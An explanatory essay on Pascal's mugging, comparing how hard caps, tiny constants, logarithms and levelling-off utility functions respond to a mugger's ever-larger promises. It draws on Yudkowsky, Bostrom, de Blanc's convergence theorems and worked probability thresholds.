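# Pascal's Mugging and Bounded Utility: Does Nearly Ignoring Additional People Solve the Problem?

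## Pascal's mugging and what a solution has to do

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. A stranger with no credentials promises or threatens something enormous and asks for a small payment. The stranger is almost certainly lying. But the standard rule for such choices is to multiply what is at stake by its probability, and if the stranger names a large enough figure, the product exceeds the payment. The name alludes to Pascal's wager, Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument that an infinite reward makes belief in God a good bet even at poor odds. The mugging involves only finite amounts, so objections to the wager that depend on the peculiar properties of infinity do not apply to it.

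Most people would keep their money, but it is difficult to identify which step in the mugger's argument they can justifiably reject. One reply is that each additional person may add less value than the one before, so that beyond some number additional people hardly count. Critics answer that an agent who hardly cares about additional people still cares a little, so the mugger need only name a larger number. The dispute belongs partly to decision theory and partly to population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people.

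### Expected utility

A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act leads to that outcome. The expected utility rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

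Suppose a rescue team can drive to a village, where it will certainly save 3 people, or dig into a collapsed building, where it has a 10 percent chance of saving 50 and will otherwise save nobody. If each life saved counts as 1, the village has an expected utility of 3 and the building has 0.1 × 50 = 5, so under expected utility theory the team should dig. At a 5 percent chance, the building's expected utility falls to 2.5 and the team should drive. The same calculation applies to very small probabilities, so one chance in a trillion of saving 5 trillion people also has an expected utility of 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility theory (2022) lists infinite or unbounded value among four major challenges to the claim that expected utility captures all rational preferences.

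### Five dollars against 3^^^^3 lives

Eliezer Yudkowsky posed the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a program that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people. For this to be true, our world would have to be a simulation inside a larger world that could run computations of any finite size, and the stranger would have to be in contact with an operator there. This is wildly improbable, but nowhere near as improbable as 3^^^^3 is large.

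The number is written in a notation that Donald Knuth introduced in 1976. One arrow (typed here as a caret) means raising to a power, and each additional arrow means repeating the previous operation.

| Expression | Unpacked | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 3^3 | 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 |
| 3^^3 | 3^(3^3) | 7,625,597,484,987 |
| 3^^^3 | 3^^(3^^3) | a tower of exponents 7,625,597,484,987 threes high |
| 3^^^^3 | 3^^^(3^^^3) | see below |

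The number on the last line is the value of the final tower in a sequence. The first tower has three threes, each later tower has as many threes as the value of the one before it, and the number of towers is one less than 3^^^3. Nobody could write out even 3^^^3 in digits, because the universe does not have enough atoms. Yet typing "3^^^3" takes five keystrokes, and a short program can define the number exactly.

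Yudkowsky's worry concerned an AI that reasons by some workable approximation of Solomonoff induction, a method for assigning probabilities that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The method considers every computer program that would produce the data seen so far, and gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) states the formula for a string of data x:

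P(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where |p| is the length of p in bits. The probability that the symbol a comes next is then P(xa)/P(x). No computer can carry out the calculation exactly, as Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains, but the method is a common idealisation of the maxim that simpler explanations deserve more credence.

But the weight depends on the program's length, not on how long it runs or how much memory it uses. Suppose the whole story, with its simulated world, its outside operator and its truthful mugger, takes a million bits to write down. Its weight is 2^(−1,000,000), or about 1 in 10^301,030. A tower of only four threes, 3^^4, already has some 3.6 trillion digits, and multiplying it by that weight removes only about 301,000 of them. The mugger can make the number far larger by adding another arrow, which adds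 only a few bits to the program.

The mugger picks one of the rare numbers of this size that have such a shorthand. A program specifying a typical number of this size would have to be about as long as the number written in binary, so its weight would shrink about as fast as the number grew.

De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved a general form of the point. With all programs listed in order, let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n gives on some fixed input. B(n) exceeds any given computable function of n for infinitely many n. Suppose the agent's probability for each hypothesis never falls below some positive computable function of the hypothesis's place in the list. If payoffs grow like B, then probability times payoff is at least 1 for infinitely many hypotheses.

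A designer can't escape the mugging by choosing the programming language carefully. Sterkenburg notes that the probabilities two languages give the same sequence can differ by any ratio, so there is a language in which the mugger's story is very long. But the penalty on the story then stays fixed while the mugger adds arrows to the number.

Strictly, the case for paying depends on how much paying lowers the chance that the people die. Several early commenters on the post argued that the chance of death is the same whether the agent pays or refuses, since a stranger this odd might equally well kill people because someone paid him. Yudkowsky replied that the two chances would have to cancel exactly. If they differed by even 2 to the power of minus a googolplex (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros), that difference multiplied by 3^^^^3 would still be practically 3^^^^3. An agent that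 calculates its probabilities has no reason to expect an exact tie. Yudkowsky did not recommend paying, and presented the case as an unsolved problem.

### A thousand quadrillion happy days

Two years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) rewrote the threat as a business proposal in *Pascal's mugging*, a three-page dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres. He promises to return tomorrow with double the money, then raises the offer to ten times as much. Pascal puts the chance that the man will keep his word at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times as much, or 20,000 livres. Pascal reasonably replies that he might see 100 livres with that probability, but that 20,000 is much less likely because he doubts that the mugger owns so much.

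The mugger claims magical powers that let him deliver any finite amount of anything. Pascal has admitted that his utility function has no upper limit and that two happy days are exactly twice as good as one for him, and he is not averse to risk. His credence (degree of belief) that the mugger has these powers is one in a quadrillion. His credence that the mugger both has them and will use them to keep any promise he makes that night, however extravagant, is one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^(−16).

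Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, which the mugger calls 1 Util. At a probability of 10^(−16) that the mugger keeps his promise, an offer of 10 quadrillion extra days would break even. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, or roughly 2.7 quadrillion years. Pascal's expected gain is 10^18 × 10^(−16) = 100 Utils, which exceeds the 1 Util he would lose, so he hands over the wallet.

Bostrom's figures are much smaller than 3^^^^3. His argument works without a theory of how to assign probabilities, as long as Pascal commits himself to the same credence in every promise before he hears it. Pascal would have done better to rely on his earlier remark about the 20,000 livres, and some people reply to the mugging that the probability must keep falling as the number grows. Pascal's mistake, if it is one, is easy to make, because once he has granted that a being might have unlimited powers, he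 would need some reason to think it less likely to deliver 1,000 quadrillion days than 10 quadrillion.

Recasting the threat as a reward also rules out one solution. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* (2010) points out that an agent could defeat the 2007 mugger by resolving in advance to ignore all blackmail, but that this policy gives no reason to refuse a trade that benefits both sides. The policy may not even solve the problem for threats. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post observed that a person can raise the same problem without a mugger, by wondering whether some everyday act might decide the fate of 3^^^^3 people somewhere. Another objected that the mugger's words provide at least slight evidence, whereas idle wondering provides none.

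### Threats stated in units of utility

Bostrom's mugger mostly offers days of Pascal's own life. A rule that gives less and less weight to additional people would not affect that offer, so its defender would have to extend it to additional days. The mugger could then switch to some other good. He already avoids the need to switch by telling Pascal that he can supply any finite amount of utility.

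The same move appeared within the first few comments on the 2007 post. One commenter suggested that our concern for deaths might flatten out, as the value of money does, so quickly that the tiny probability would still make the threat negligible. The reply was that the mugger could instead threaten a certain amount of net harm without saying how he would cause it. Nick Tarleton's version of this reply, recorded in *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging* (2010), is the one that lasted. In it, the mugger threatens 3^^^^3 units of disutility, as measured by the victim's own utility function, instead of deaths. Disutility is negative utility, so the threat now covers whatever the victim considers bad, in whatever quantity it takes to reach that total. Michael Vassar had proposed counting any number of identical lives as one, arguing that 3^^^^3 distinct human beings are impossible. Tarleton noted that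 the new wording makes this proposal irrelevant too.

When the mugger threatens a number of people, the agent's declining concern for each additional person reduces the threat's effect. Suppose someone values a million additional people at only 1,000 units and a trillion at a million units, and the pattern continues upward. The mugger can still reach any total he likes by raising the headcount. He can avoid this conversion by stating the threat in units of utility. That fails only if no outcome matches his description, as when the agent's utilities have a maximum and a minimum less than 3^^^^3 units apart. The commenter who first restated the threat made this exception explicitly. The agent needs a limit on how good things can get to resist promises, and a limit on how bad they can get to resist threats.

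A fair objection to the restated threat is that it names a quantity of disutility without describing a state of the world that contains it. *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging* argues that such a state might take far more bits to describe than the number does. If utility could grow only as fast as the complexity of the scenario, large stakes would automatically be improbable. Wei Dai replied in the discussion that a program could search all possible scenarios until it found one that the victim's brain rates at minus 3^^^^3. The description would then need only the brain and the number, which is short enough for the mugger. A commenter called komponisto pointed out that the search works only if the brain can compute its own ratings, and that no brain could do so if the ratings tracked complexity, because complexity in this sense is uncomputable. Dai conceded the point. The restated threat therefore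 has a narrow gap, but it still works on anyone whose valuations are unbounded and computable.

### Common units and three tests

To compare proposals, let one life saved at the present margin count as 1. Assume that $5,000 given to an effective charity saves one life, so that $5 counts as 0.001. This assumption is about right. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated $3,500 to $5,500 per life for its top charities, according to the forum post *Can Bill Gates Save A Life for Under $2,000?*, and GiveWell's *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?* (2023) includes a later figure of about $3,000 for preventive malaria treatment in Nigeria. Using $3,000 would raise the value of $5 to about 0.0017, which is not an important difference here.

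The agent should then pay whenever the probability multiplied by the value at stake exceeds 0.001. If every life counts equally and the agent has the same credence as Bostrom's Pascal, 10^(−16), any promise of more than 10 trillion lives is enough. A solution has to improve on this, as judged by three tests.

A solution must ensure that naming a larger number eventually stops working. More exactly, there must be some probability above zero at which no promise, however large, is worth 0.001 to the agent. Forcing the mugger to name larger numbers is not enough, because he can do so easily.

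The agent must also refuse at the credence a reasonable person would give the mugger. If an agent can gain at most 100 trillion units from any promise, promising larger numbers eventually stops working. But at Bostrom's stipulated credence of 10^(−16), the best promise still has an expected value of 0.01 units, ten times the price, so the agent pays. Sensible people might choose a higher or lower credence, but they must base it on the evidence, including evidence about how often people are wrong when they feel this sure, and not on a wish to keep the five dollars.

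A solution must also preserve ordinary judgments about saving and creating people. An agent who valued nobody would never pay the mugger, but would be useless as a model of good judgment. After an earthquake, a rescue that saves 2,000 people should count for clearly more than one that saves 1,000, even though eight billion others are alive elsewhere. Judgments about creating people are less settled, since some philosophers think that adding a happy person to the world makes it no better. These judgments are still relevant because the 2007 mugger would have to create his 3^^^^3 victims before he could kill them.

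## Four ways of nearly ignoring additional people

The critics' objection to discounting additional people has two premises. The first is that one more person always adds something to the utility of the outcome, however many people there already are. The second is that the mugger can promise any finite number of people without lowering the agent's credence in him below some fixed probability p. Together they seem to imply that some number of people is large enough to justify paying.

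Let u(n) be the utility that n additional people add, and c the price. The agent should pay if p × u(n) > c, or equivalently if u(n) > c/p. At a price of 0.001 and a probability p of 10^(−100), u(n) must exceed 10^97. If every person adds some utility, u(n) keeps rising as n grows, but it may never reach 10^97, just as the sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on keeps rising without reaching 1.

The objection therefore needs the stronger premise that u is unbounded above, meaning that for any finite figure, some finite number of people adds more utility than that. An unbounded function need not give any outcome infinite utility. The discussion under *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a 2025 forum post in favour of bounded utility, gives the example of an agent that counts paper clips. Its utility has no upper limit but is finite in every world that anyone could describe. The mugger can overcome any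 p greater than zero if u is unbounded above, but if u never exceeds some limit L, no promise works once p is below c/L.

The premise about credence is open to dispute too. If the agent's probability falls as the promise grows, the mugger needs p(n) × u(n) to exceed c for some n. An agent who values people linearly is safe only if p(n) stays below c/n. An agent who discounts additional people needs p(n) to stay below c/u(n), which shrinks more slowly, so less scepticism is enough. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, leave the agent's values unchanged and propose a "many muggers" reply, modelled on the objection to Pascal's wager that there are many possible gods. The calculations below hold p fixed at 10^(−100) to isolate the effect of discounting.

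"Beyond some number, additional people hardly count" could describe at least four different functions. In the versions below, N is 10 billion and the first additional person counts as exactly or almost exactly 1.

| Function | Utility of n additional people | Value of the next person |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | n up to N, then N | 1, then 0 |
| Tiny constant | n up to N, then N + 10^(−30) × (n − N) | 1, then 10^(−30) |
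| Logarithm | N ln(1 + n/N) | about N/(N + n) |
| Levelling off | N × n/(N + n) | about N²/(N + n)² |

For rescues of ordinary size the four are almost indistinguishable. They come apart as the numbers grow:

| Additional people | Hard cap | Tiny constant | Logarithm | Levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 billion | 10 billion | 10 billion | 6.9 billion | 5 billion |
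| 1 trillion | 10 billion | 10 billion | 46 billion | 9.9 billion |
| 10^127 | 10 billion | 10^97 | 2.7 trillion | just under 10 billion |
| e^(10^87) | 10 billion | more than 10^(10^86) | about 10^97 | just under 10 billion |

### A hard cap

The agent with the hard cap refuses the mugger. The mugger's best possible promise is worth 10^10 × 10^(−100) = 10^(−90), and naming a larger number doesn't change that. The objection doesn't apply to this agent, because person number 10,000,000,001 adds nothing.

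Few people defend such a cap. The agent has no preference between saving 10 billion people and saving 20 billion, even when both rescues are free and certain to succeed. If it has already saved 10 billion, it would choose five dollars over saving 10 billion more. Nothing about the person just past the cap could explain the sudden drop from 1 to 0, since that person's life may be exactly like the previous person's. And once 20 billion people are safe, losing any one of them makes no difference to the agent, although losing all of them would be a catastrophe.

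Forum arguments about bounded utility often stall here because one side means the hard cap and the other means a function that levels off gradually. Both functions are bounded, but the agent stops caring about additional people only under the hard cap.

### A tiny constant value

Someone who finds the cap too harsh might let every person past the first 10 billion count for a little, say 10^(−30). That is too little to notice in an ordinary decision. A trillion such people would together count for 10^(−18), or a million-billionth of the value of five dollars.

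The mugger needs u(n) to reach 10^97. At 10^(−30) per person, that takes about 10^97 ÷ 10^(−30) = 10^127 people. With a probability of 10^(−100), the offer then has an expected value of 10^97 × 10^(−100) = 0.001, which equals the value of the five dollars. If he promises ten times as many people, the offer is worth ten times as much as the five dollars. The universe has only about 10^80 atoms, but the mugger has already claimed powers from outside it, and he can write out 10^127 in 128 digits.

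Making the constant smaller only increases the number of people the mugger has to promise. He needs about c/(p × ε) people, where ε is the constant. Since p and ε appear only as a product, valuing additional people at 10^(−30) has the same effect on very large promises as valuing them fully and thinking the mugger 10^30 times less likely to be telling the truth. If ε were 10^(−1,000), he would need 10^1,097 people. The critics are therefore right about this function for any positive constant.

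### A value that shrinks towards zero

The next proposal is to let the value of an additional person keep falling. Under the logarithm, the next person counts for 1/2 when there are 10 billion additional people and about 1/101 when there are a trillion. The value of the next person eventually falls below any positive constant. A logarithm is also a standard model of how the value of extra money declines as someone gets richer, so it is a natural choice for anyone who thinks that concern for lives declines similarly.

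To reach 10^97, the mugger needs ln(1 + n/N) to equal 10^87, so n must be about 10^10 × e^(10^87). The factor of 10^10 is negligible because it adds only ten digits to the roughly 4 × 10^86 digits of e^(10^87). 3^^5, a tower of five threes, is larger than this n, because its digit count is itself a number with trillions of digits. The mugger therefore needs no more than 3^^5 people, and 3^^^3, a tower of trillions of threes, is vastly more than enough.

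At the point where this agent starts to pay, the next person is worth about e^(−10^87), far less than 10^(−30). The agent pays anyway because the values of all the people before that one add up to a large enough total.

Flattening the curve further doesn't help. A commenter on Kosonen's *Introduction to Expected Value Fanaticism* points out that even log log x tends to infinity. If the agent takes the logarithm twice, the mugger needs a tower of six threes instead of five, and each further logarithm adds one more three. An agent who took a trillion logarithms would still pay the mugger if 3^^^3 people were at stake.

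### A total that approaches a limit

Whether the total is unbounded depends on how quickly the value of each additional person falls. Two famous series show the difference:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ...

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ...

In both series, every term is positive and the terms shrink towards zero. The sum of the first, the harmonic series, grows without limit, because 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. But it grows very slowly. The first million terms add up to about 14.4, and it takes about 1.5 × 10^43 terms to pass 100.

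The second series never reaches 2. Its first term is 1, and each later term 1/k² is smaller than 1/(k − 1) − 1/k. Through the nth term, those differences add up to 1 − 1/n, so the terms after the first add up to less than 1. The total approaches π²/6, or about 1.645. Infinitely many additional people, each with a positive value, can therefore have a finite total value.

If the second additional person counted for 1/4 and the third for 1/9, an agent responding to an earthquake would see little value in saving more than the first few people. The functions in the table avoid this by spreading the decline over billions of people. Under the logarithm, the value of the next person declines like the terms of the harmonic series. Squaring that value gives the function that levels off, whose total approaches 10 billion. At a probability of 10^(−100), an agent with this function values every possible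 promise at less than 10^(−90), as the agent with the cap does, and so refuses them all. The critics' inference therefore fails for this function, even though every additional person still counts.

The agent whose function levels off can care more about the next person than the agent with the tiny constant does, even though the mugger can exploit only the second agent. Between 10 billion and 10^25 additional people, the next person is worth more under the function that levels off. With 10 billion additional people, for example, the next counts for about 1/4 under that function and 10^(−30) under the tiny constant. So we can't infer from how little an agent cares about additional people at any particular point whether a larger promise will eventually succeed.

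Ordinary judgments can't settle which function a person has either. A rescue of a million people is worth 999,950 under the logarithm and 999,900 under the function that levels off, and nobody's moral intuitions are accurate enough to choose between those figures. Even if each person's value declines faster than the harmonic series, the total may still grow without limit. It does so if person k counts for 1/(k ln k), which is smaller than 1/k for every k above 2, but if person k counts for 1/k^1.01, the total levels off at about 100.6. Someone who reports that their concern for others is "sublinear", meaning that it grows less than proportionally with the number of people, therefore hasn't said whether it has a limit. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* uses that word to explain why a mugger's very large number of people is uninteresting. The explanation works only because the piece also holds that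 the value levels off towards a fixed amount.

The protection depends on the size of the limit, which here sets the threshold probability at 10^(−13). An early commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* gave the general rule that an agent whose utilities differ by a factor of X risks staking everything on scenarios with a probability of only 1/X.

### More lives still rank above fewer

Under the function that levels off, 20 billion additional people are better than 10 billion, and 3^^^3 + 1 are better than 3^^^3. If two rescues are equally likely to succeed, cost the same and have the same result when they fail, the agent always chooses the one that saves more people. An agent with linear valuation would make the same choices in these cases.

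The two agents disagree about some risks. Suppose one option saves 10 billion people for certain and the other has a 60 percent chance of saving a trillion and otherwise saves nobody. The agent with linear valuation gambles, since the gamble has an expected value of 600 billion and the certain rescue a value of 10 billion. The agent whose utility levels off also gambles, rating the certain rescue at 5 billion and the gamble at 0.6 × 9.9 billion, or about 5.9 billion. If the chance falls to 40 percent, this second agent values the gamble at less than 4 billion and prefers the certain rescue, but the first agent still gambles. Wilkinson notes in a footnote to *In defence of fanaticism* that if utility is an increasing but bounded function of value, arbitrarily large amounts of additional value can add arbitrarily little utility.

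The agreement about certain outcomes has an exception when something other than people is at stake. After about 306 billion additional people, the next one adds less than 0.001, the current value of five dollars. An agent who gives money a fixed value of its own would then take the five dollars instead of saving one more person. If the agent values money only for the lives it can save, the value of the five dollars falls along with theirs, and the agent has no reason to prefer the money.

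### Expected utilities that don't exist

The problem so far has come from a single promise, but an agent who assigns probabilities to programs also has to consider all the promises that nobody has made. An unbounded utility function can then leave the agent unable to evaluate any act.

De Blanc's 2007 theorem applies the fast-growing function B(n), the largest output from the first n programs, to this problem. An agent faces an environment that takes a natural number as input and returns a natural number. The agent has tried some inputs, and its hypotheses include every computable function that fits the results. Each of these functions has at least the computable minimum probability described earlier, though the probabilities themselves need not be computable. The agent's utility depends on the environment's output, and the utility's absolute value must be at least as large as that of some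 unbounded computable function.

Under these assumptions, the expected utility of any untried input is a series with infinitely many terms of size 1 or more, so it can't converge. A bounded function always gives a convergent series. A computable utility function therefore has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

De Blanc's proof still applies when utility grows slowly. For any program that outputs a number m, he constructs a hypothesis about the environment that reproduces everything the agent has observed and then searches for an output whose utility is at least m in absolute value. If utility grows like a logarithm, the search takes longer, but running time doesn't reduce the hypothesis's guaranteed minimum probability. A program can still calculate that minimum from the original program's place in the list, so the earlier comparison with B(n) applies unchanged.

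De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent that repeatedly acts and receives perceptions. The agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, with a computable minimum as before. Its utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of its perceptions. The utility function need not be computable, but for any number there must be a finite sequence of perceptions from which a program can certify that utility will exceed that number. Every computable utility function that is unbounded above meets this condition.

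The expected utility of any policy is then either undefined or positive infinity. If the function is unbounded below in the same way, the expected utility is undefined or negative infinity, and if it is unbounded in both directions, the expected utility is undefined. The theorem applies to the agent at any stage, as long as utility remains unbounded over the futures compatible with what it has seen. Such an agent can't use expected utility to decide whether to pay the mugger, or to make everyday decisions.

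In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, Nick Tarleton recalled de Blanc telling him that any consistent utility function must have an upper bound. The result in de Blanc's 2009 paper is narrower because it assumes that utility depends on the agent's perceptions. De Blanc calls this "perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption" in the paper, and compares it to caring about one's perceptions of family and friends instead of caring about them. Someone who values additional people presumably cares whether they exist, including people in distant worlds whom that person will never perceive. The theorem doesn't cover that utility function. A similar argument would work if the agent considered every hypothesis of the form "someone creates as many people as this program outputs" and gave each a computable minimum probability. That is a further assumption, though a plausible one about an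 agent who takes the mugger seriously.

Convergence also depends on the probabilities. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* describes an agent that gains 1 unit of utility for every planet in the universe and assigns probability 2^(−n) to there being exactly n planets. Its utility is unbounded, but its expected utility is 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + ... = 2. Another commenter replied that this requires a very strange prior that penalises large numbers for being large. Solomonoff's method doesn't include such a penalty, and de Blanc's assumptions rule it out for the outcomes that matter. He does suggest, as one possible solution, considering fewer hypotheses by leaving out some computable environments.

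### Unbounded but uncomputable

The theorems don't rule out an unbounded utility function that no program can calculate or usefully estimate from below. One candidate is the function mentioned earlier that grows only as fast as the complexity of the scenario. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* called g thought it fitted our feelings, since killing 3^^^^^3 puppies doesn't feel much worse than killing 3^^^^3. Yudkowsky awarded g a mock prize for scope insensitivity, the failure to respond to differences in number.

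Wei Dai raised a better objection in the discussion of *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging*. Suppose a distant simulation contains 3^^^^3 copies of a utopian planet and 3^^^^3 copies of a slightly worse one. A button would turn X of the better planets into copies of the worse one, where X is a random number with 10^100 digits. Pressing it makes the simulation much harder to describe, because the description has to include X. If utility equalled complexity, the agent would want to press the button. Komponisto, who was defending the proposal, answered that complexity should only limit how high utility can go, and that utility should never rise when things get worse.

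With that ceiling, a promise worth 1,000 units would need a description of at least about 1,000 bits, so its probability would be around 2^(−1,000). But the agent would have to care so little about large increases in population that most objections to a bounded utility function would also apply to its own.

Such an agent may not have finite expected utilities. De Blanc gives the example of a function that sets the utility of a sequence of perceptions equal to its complexity, and states that every policy then has finite expected utility. That is true if the probability halves with each step down the list of programs, but Solomonoff's weights depend on program length and fall much more slowly along the list. Outcomes labelled by the number n get a weight of at least some constant times 1/(n (log n)²), and most take about log n bits to describe. Multiplying the two gives terms of about 1/(n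 log n), whose sum grows without limit, as with the people who counted for 1/(k ln k).

De Blanc suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest approach. If every outcome's utility lies between −L and L, the expected utility must too, whatever the probabilities are.

Even if every option has a finite expected utility, there may be no best option. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that combines Solomonoff's method with maximising expected utility, and adds a continuity condition to ensure that an optimal policy exists. Without this condition, the agent may face a choice in which it should act eventually but always does better by waiting one more step. This happens, for example, if acting at step t has a utility of 1 − 1/t and never acting has a utility of 0, even though utility never exceeds 1. The function that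 levels off has a similar problem, because an agent who could create any finite number of people without giving anything up would have no best number to choose. Under the hard cap, no number would be better than 10 billion.

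## How small a probability can still win under a bound

An agent whose utility has an upper limit pays some muggers and refuses others, depending on how likely it thinks they are to deliver. Let R be the upper limit minus the utility of the present situation, and let c be the price. No promise can add more than R, so if paying raises the chance of the promised outcome by p, the expected gain is at most p × R. If p × R is no greater than c, the agent never does better by paying. If p × R is greater than c, a large enough promise makes paying worthwhile, because the gain u(n) approaches R as n grows and so eventually exceeds c/p. The threshold probability is therefore c/R.

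For the function that levels off at 10 billion, R is 10^10 and the threshold for a price of 0.001 is 10^(−13), or one in ten trillion. The table gives the number of people the mugger's promise must exceed.

| Agent's credence | Linear valuation | Levelling off at 10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10^(−12) | 1 billion | 1.1 billion |
| 2 × 10^(−13) | 5 billion | 10 billion |
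| 1.01 × 10^(−13) | 9.9 billion | 1 trillion |
| 10^(−13) | 10 billion | no number is enough |
| 10^(−16) | 10 trillion | no number is enough |

With a bound, the mugger can't always make up for low credibility by naming a larger number. But a mugger who is credible enough still gets the money, and he doesn't need to promise 3^^^^3 lives to do it. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* warns that anyone can extract free money from an agent who gives in to muggings, and says that a bounded utility function prevents this, but it does so only when the agent's credence is below the threshold. If the agent's credence is 10^(−12), a promise of a trillion lives is worth almost ten times the price, and another stranger can make the same promise tomorrow.

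The threshold also rises with the price. At a credence of 10^(−16), the agent in the table refuses to hand over five dollars but would hand over almost half a cent. At 10^(−12) it would pay up to $50, and at one in a million up to about $50 million, if charities could go on saving lives at $5,000 each. So the agent gives every probability its full weight, and only the value at stake has a limit. Kaj Sotala's *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) instead proposes a threshold below which the agent ignores probabilities.

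The size of an upper limit on utility matters only relative to the price. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves all the agent's preferences unchanged, so we could set the remaining value in the table at 1, and five dollars would then have a utility of 10^(−13). We therefore can't tell which muggers someone would pay just from knowing that their utilities lie between 0 and 1.

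An early commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* warned that a range of X exposes an agent to gambles at a probability of 1/X. Here X is the ratio R/c. The commenter also inferred that people who think it silly to bank on a probability of 1/X have utilities that span a range smaller than X. Another reader replied that these people's judgments of silliness might not match their utility function. The commenter granted that the intuition that we should add up benefits across people conflicts with the intuition that we should behave "like a sane human being". The inference also assumes that the person maximises expected utility. Someone who ignores tiny probabilities would refuse the same gambles even without a bound.

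The probability threshold for threats depends on the distance from the agent's present utility down to the lower bound. An agent can have a high threshold for promises and a very low one for threats.

### What ordinary valuations commit an agent to

A low upper limit on utility could raise the probability an agent needs before it pays, but the limit has to be high enough to account for everything the agent cares about. Suppose that the next N people are together worth at least half as much as N lives at the present margin. A promise of N people then has an expected value of at least p × N/2. This exceeds c whenever p is greater than 2c/N, so the agent pays at any probability above that.

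This result holds whether the function levels off gradually, stops rising abruptly or keeps rising after the first N people. It also depends little on the fraction. If the next N people are worth only a hundredth of N lives instead of half, the figure becomes 100c/N, which is 50 times higher. That is a small change compared with the range of values that people propose for N.

Ten billion is somewhat more than the number of people now alive, but estimates of how many people will live in the future go much higher. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a forum essay, takes 10^24 as the main estimate in Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's case for strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) quotes an estimate by Bostrom of at least 10^52 future lives.

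| N | Pays five dollars at any probability above |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | one in a million |
| 10^10 | 2 × 10^(−13) |
| 10^24 | 2 × 10^(−27) |
| 10^52 | 2 × 10^(−55) |

Few people have a settled view about what 10^52 lives are worth. But many think that human extinction would be far worse than a disaster that killed nearly everyone and left enough survivors to rebuild, usually because extinction would mean the loss of all later generations. If that loss counts for a thousand times as much as 10 billion lives, R is at least 10^13 and the threshold is at most 10^(−16), which is the credence Pascal has in Bostrom's story. A person can give later generations this much weight without thinking that value is proportional to the number of lives.

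If the agent must refuse at a probability of one in a million, R can be no more than 1,000 and N no more than 2,000. If the function levels off at 1,000, a rescue of 1,000 people counts for 500 and a rescue of 2,000 for 667, which is tolerable. But a rescue of 10,000 counts for 909 and a rescue of a million for only 999. The agent would therefore rather save 10,000 people for certain than take a 90 percent chance of saving a million, which would make it a bad choice to run a relief agency.

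### What credence a mugger deserves

A threshold of 10^(−13) is high enough only if the mugger deserves less credence than that. In Bostrom's version, Pascal's credence is stipulated to be 10^(−16). Yudkowsky, as quoted in the forum post *Thresholds for Pascal’s Mugging* (2025), puts the chance that a given stranger is a "Matrix Lord", someone with powers from outside our world, below 1 in 10^18. Yet he also doubts that anyone can be 99.99 percent confident that 53 is a prime number. These views are compatible, because a claim about a stranger's secret powers is far more specific than the possibility of an arithmetic mistake. But the second view is a reminder of how often people are wrong when they feel sure. The Matrix Lord figure is also only an upper bound on p, the difference that paying makes.

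*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue on the assumption that Pascal will misjudge these probabilities. Pascal expects to meet another mugger tomorrow and thinks his credence could be 10^(−12) or 10^(−20), depending on how the man looks. An agent with an R of 10^10 would pay at the first figure and refuse at the second. If the agent gives each figure an even chance of being right, it should use the average, about 5 × 10^(−13), which is above the threshold, so it pays. Uncertainty spread evenly over orders of magnitude pushes the average towards the top of the range. Russell's smaller example uses 10^(−16), 10^(−15) and 10^(−14), which average about 3.7 × 10^(−15), well above the middle one.

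Russell also derives the stranger result that Pascal can end up planning to trust the muggers who strike him as least trustworthy. Suppose half of all muggers have a probability of 10^(−16) of being honest and half have 10^(−20), and Pascal guesses at random which kind he has met. Each mugger hears Pascal's estimate and offers just enough happy days to make the deal look worth 1.5 times the wallet. Planning in advance, Pascal knows that his guess carries no information and that the average probability is about 5 × 10^(−17). If he guesses high, the offer is 1.5 × 10^16 days, which is worth about 0.75 of the wallet, so he should refuse. If he guesses low, the offer is 1.5 × 10^20 days, which is worth more than 7,500 wallets, so he should accept.

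Pascal is in this position because a mugger can always compensate for a low estimate with a larger offer. A bound would prevent this. If nothing could be worth more than 10^16 days to Pascal, no offer would be worth more than about half the wallet, and he should plan to refuse both kinds of mugger. Russell's Pascal has no such limit, and his friend Arnauld has to admit that allowing for errors changes how large an offer must be, but a mugger can still make one large enough.

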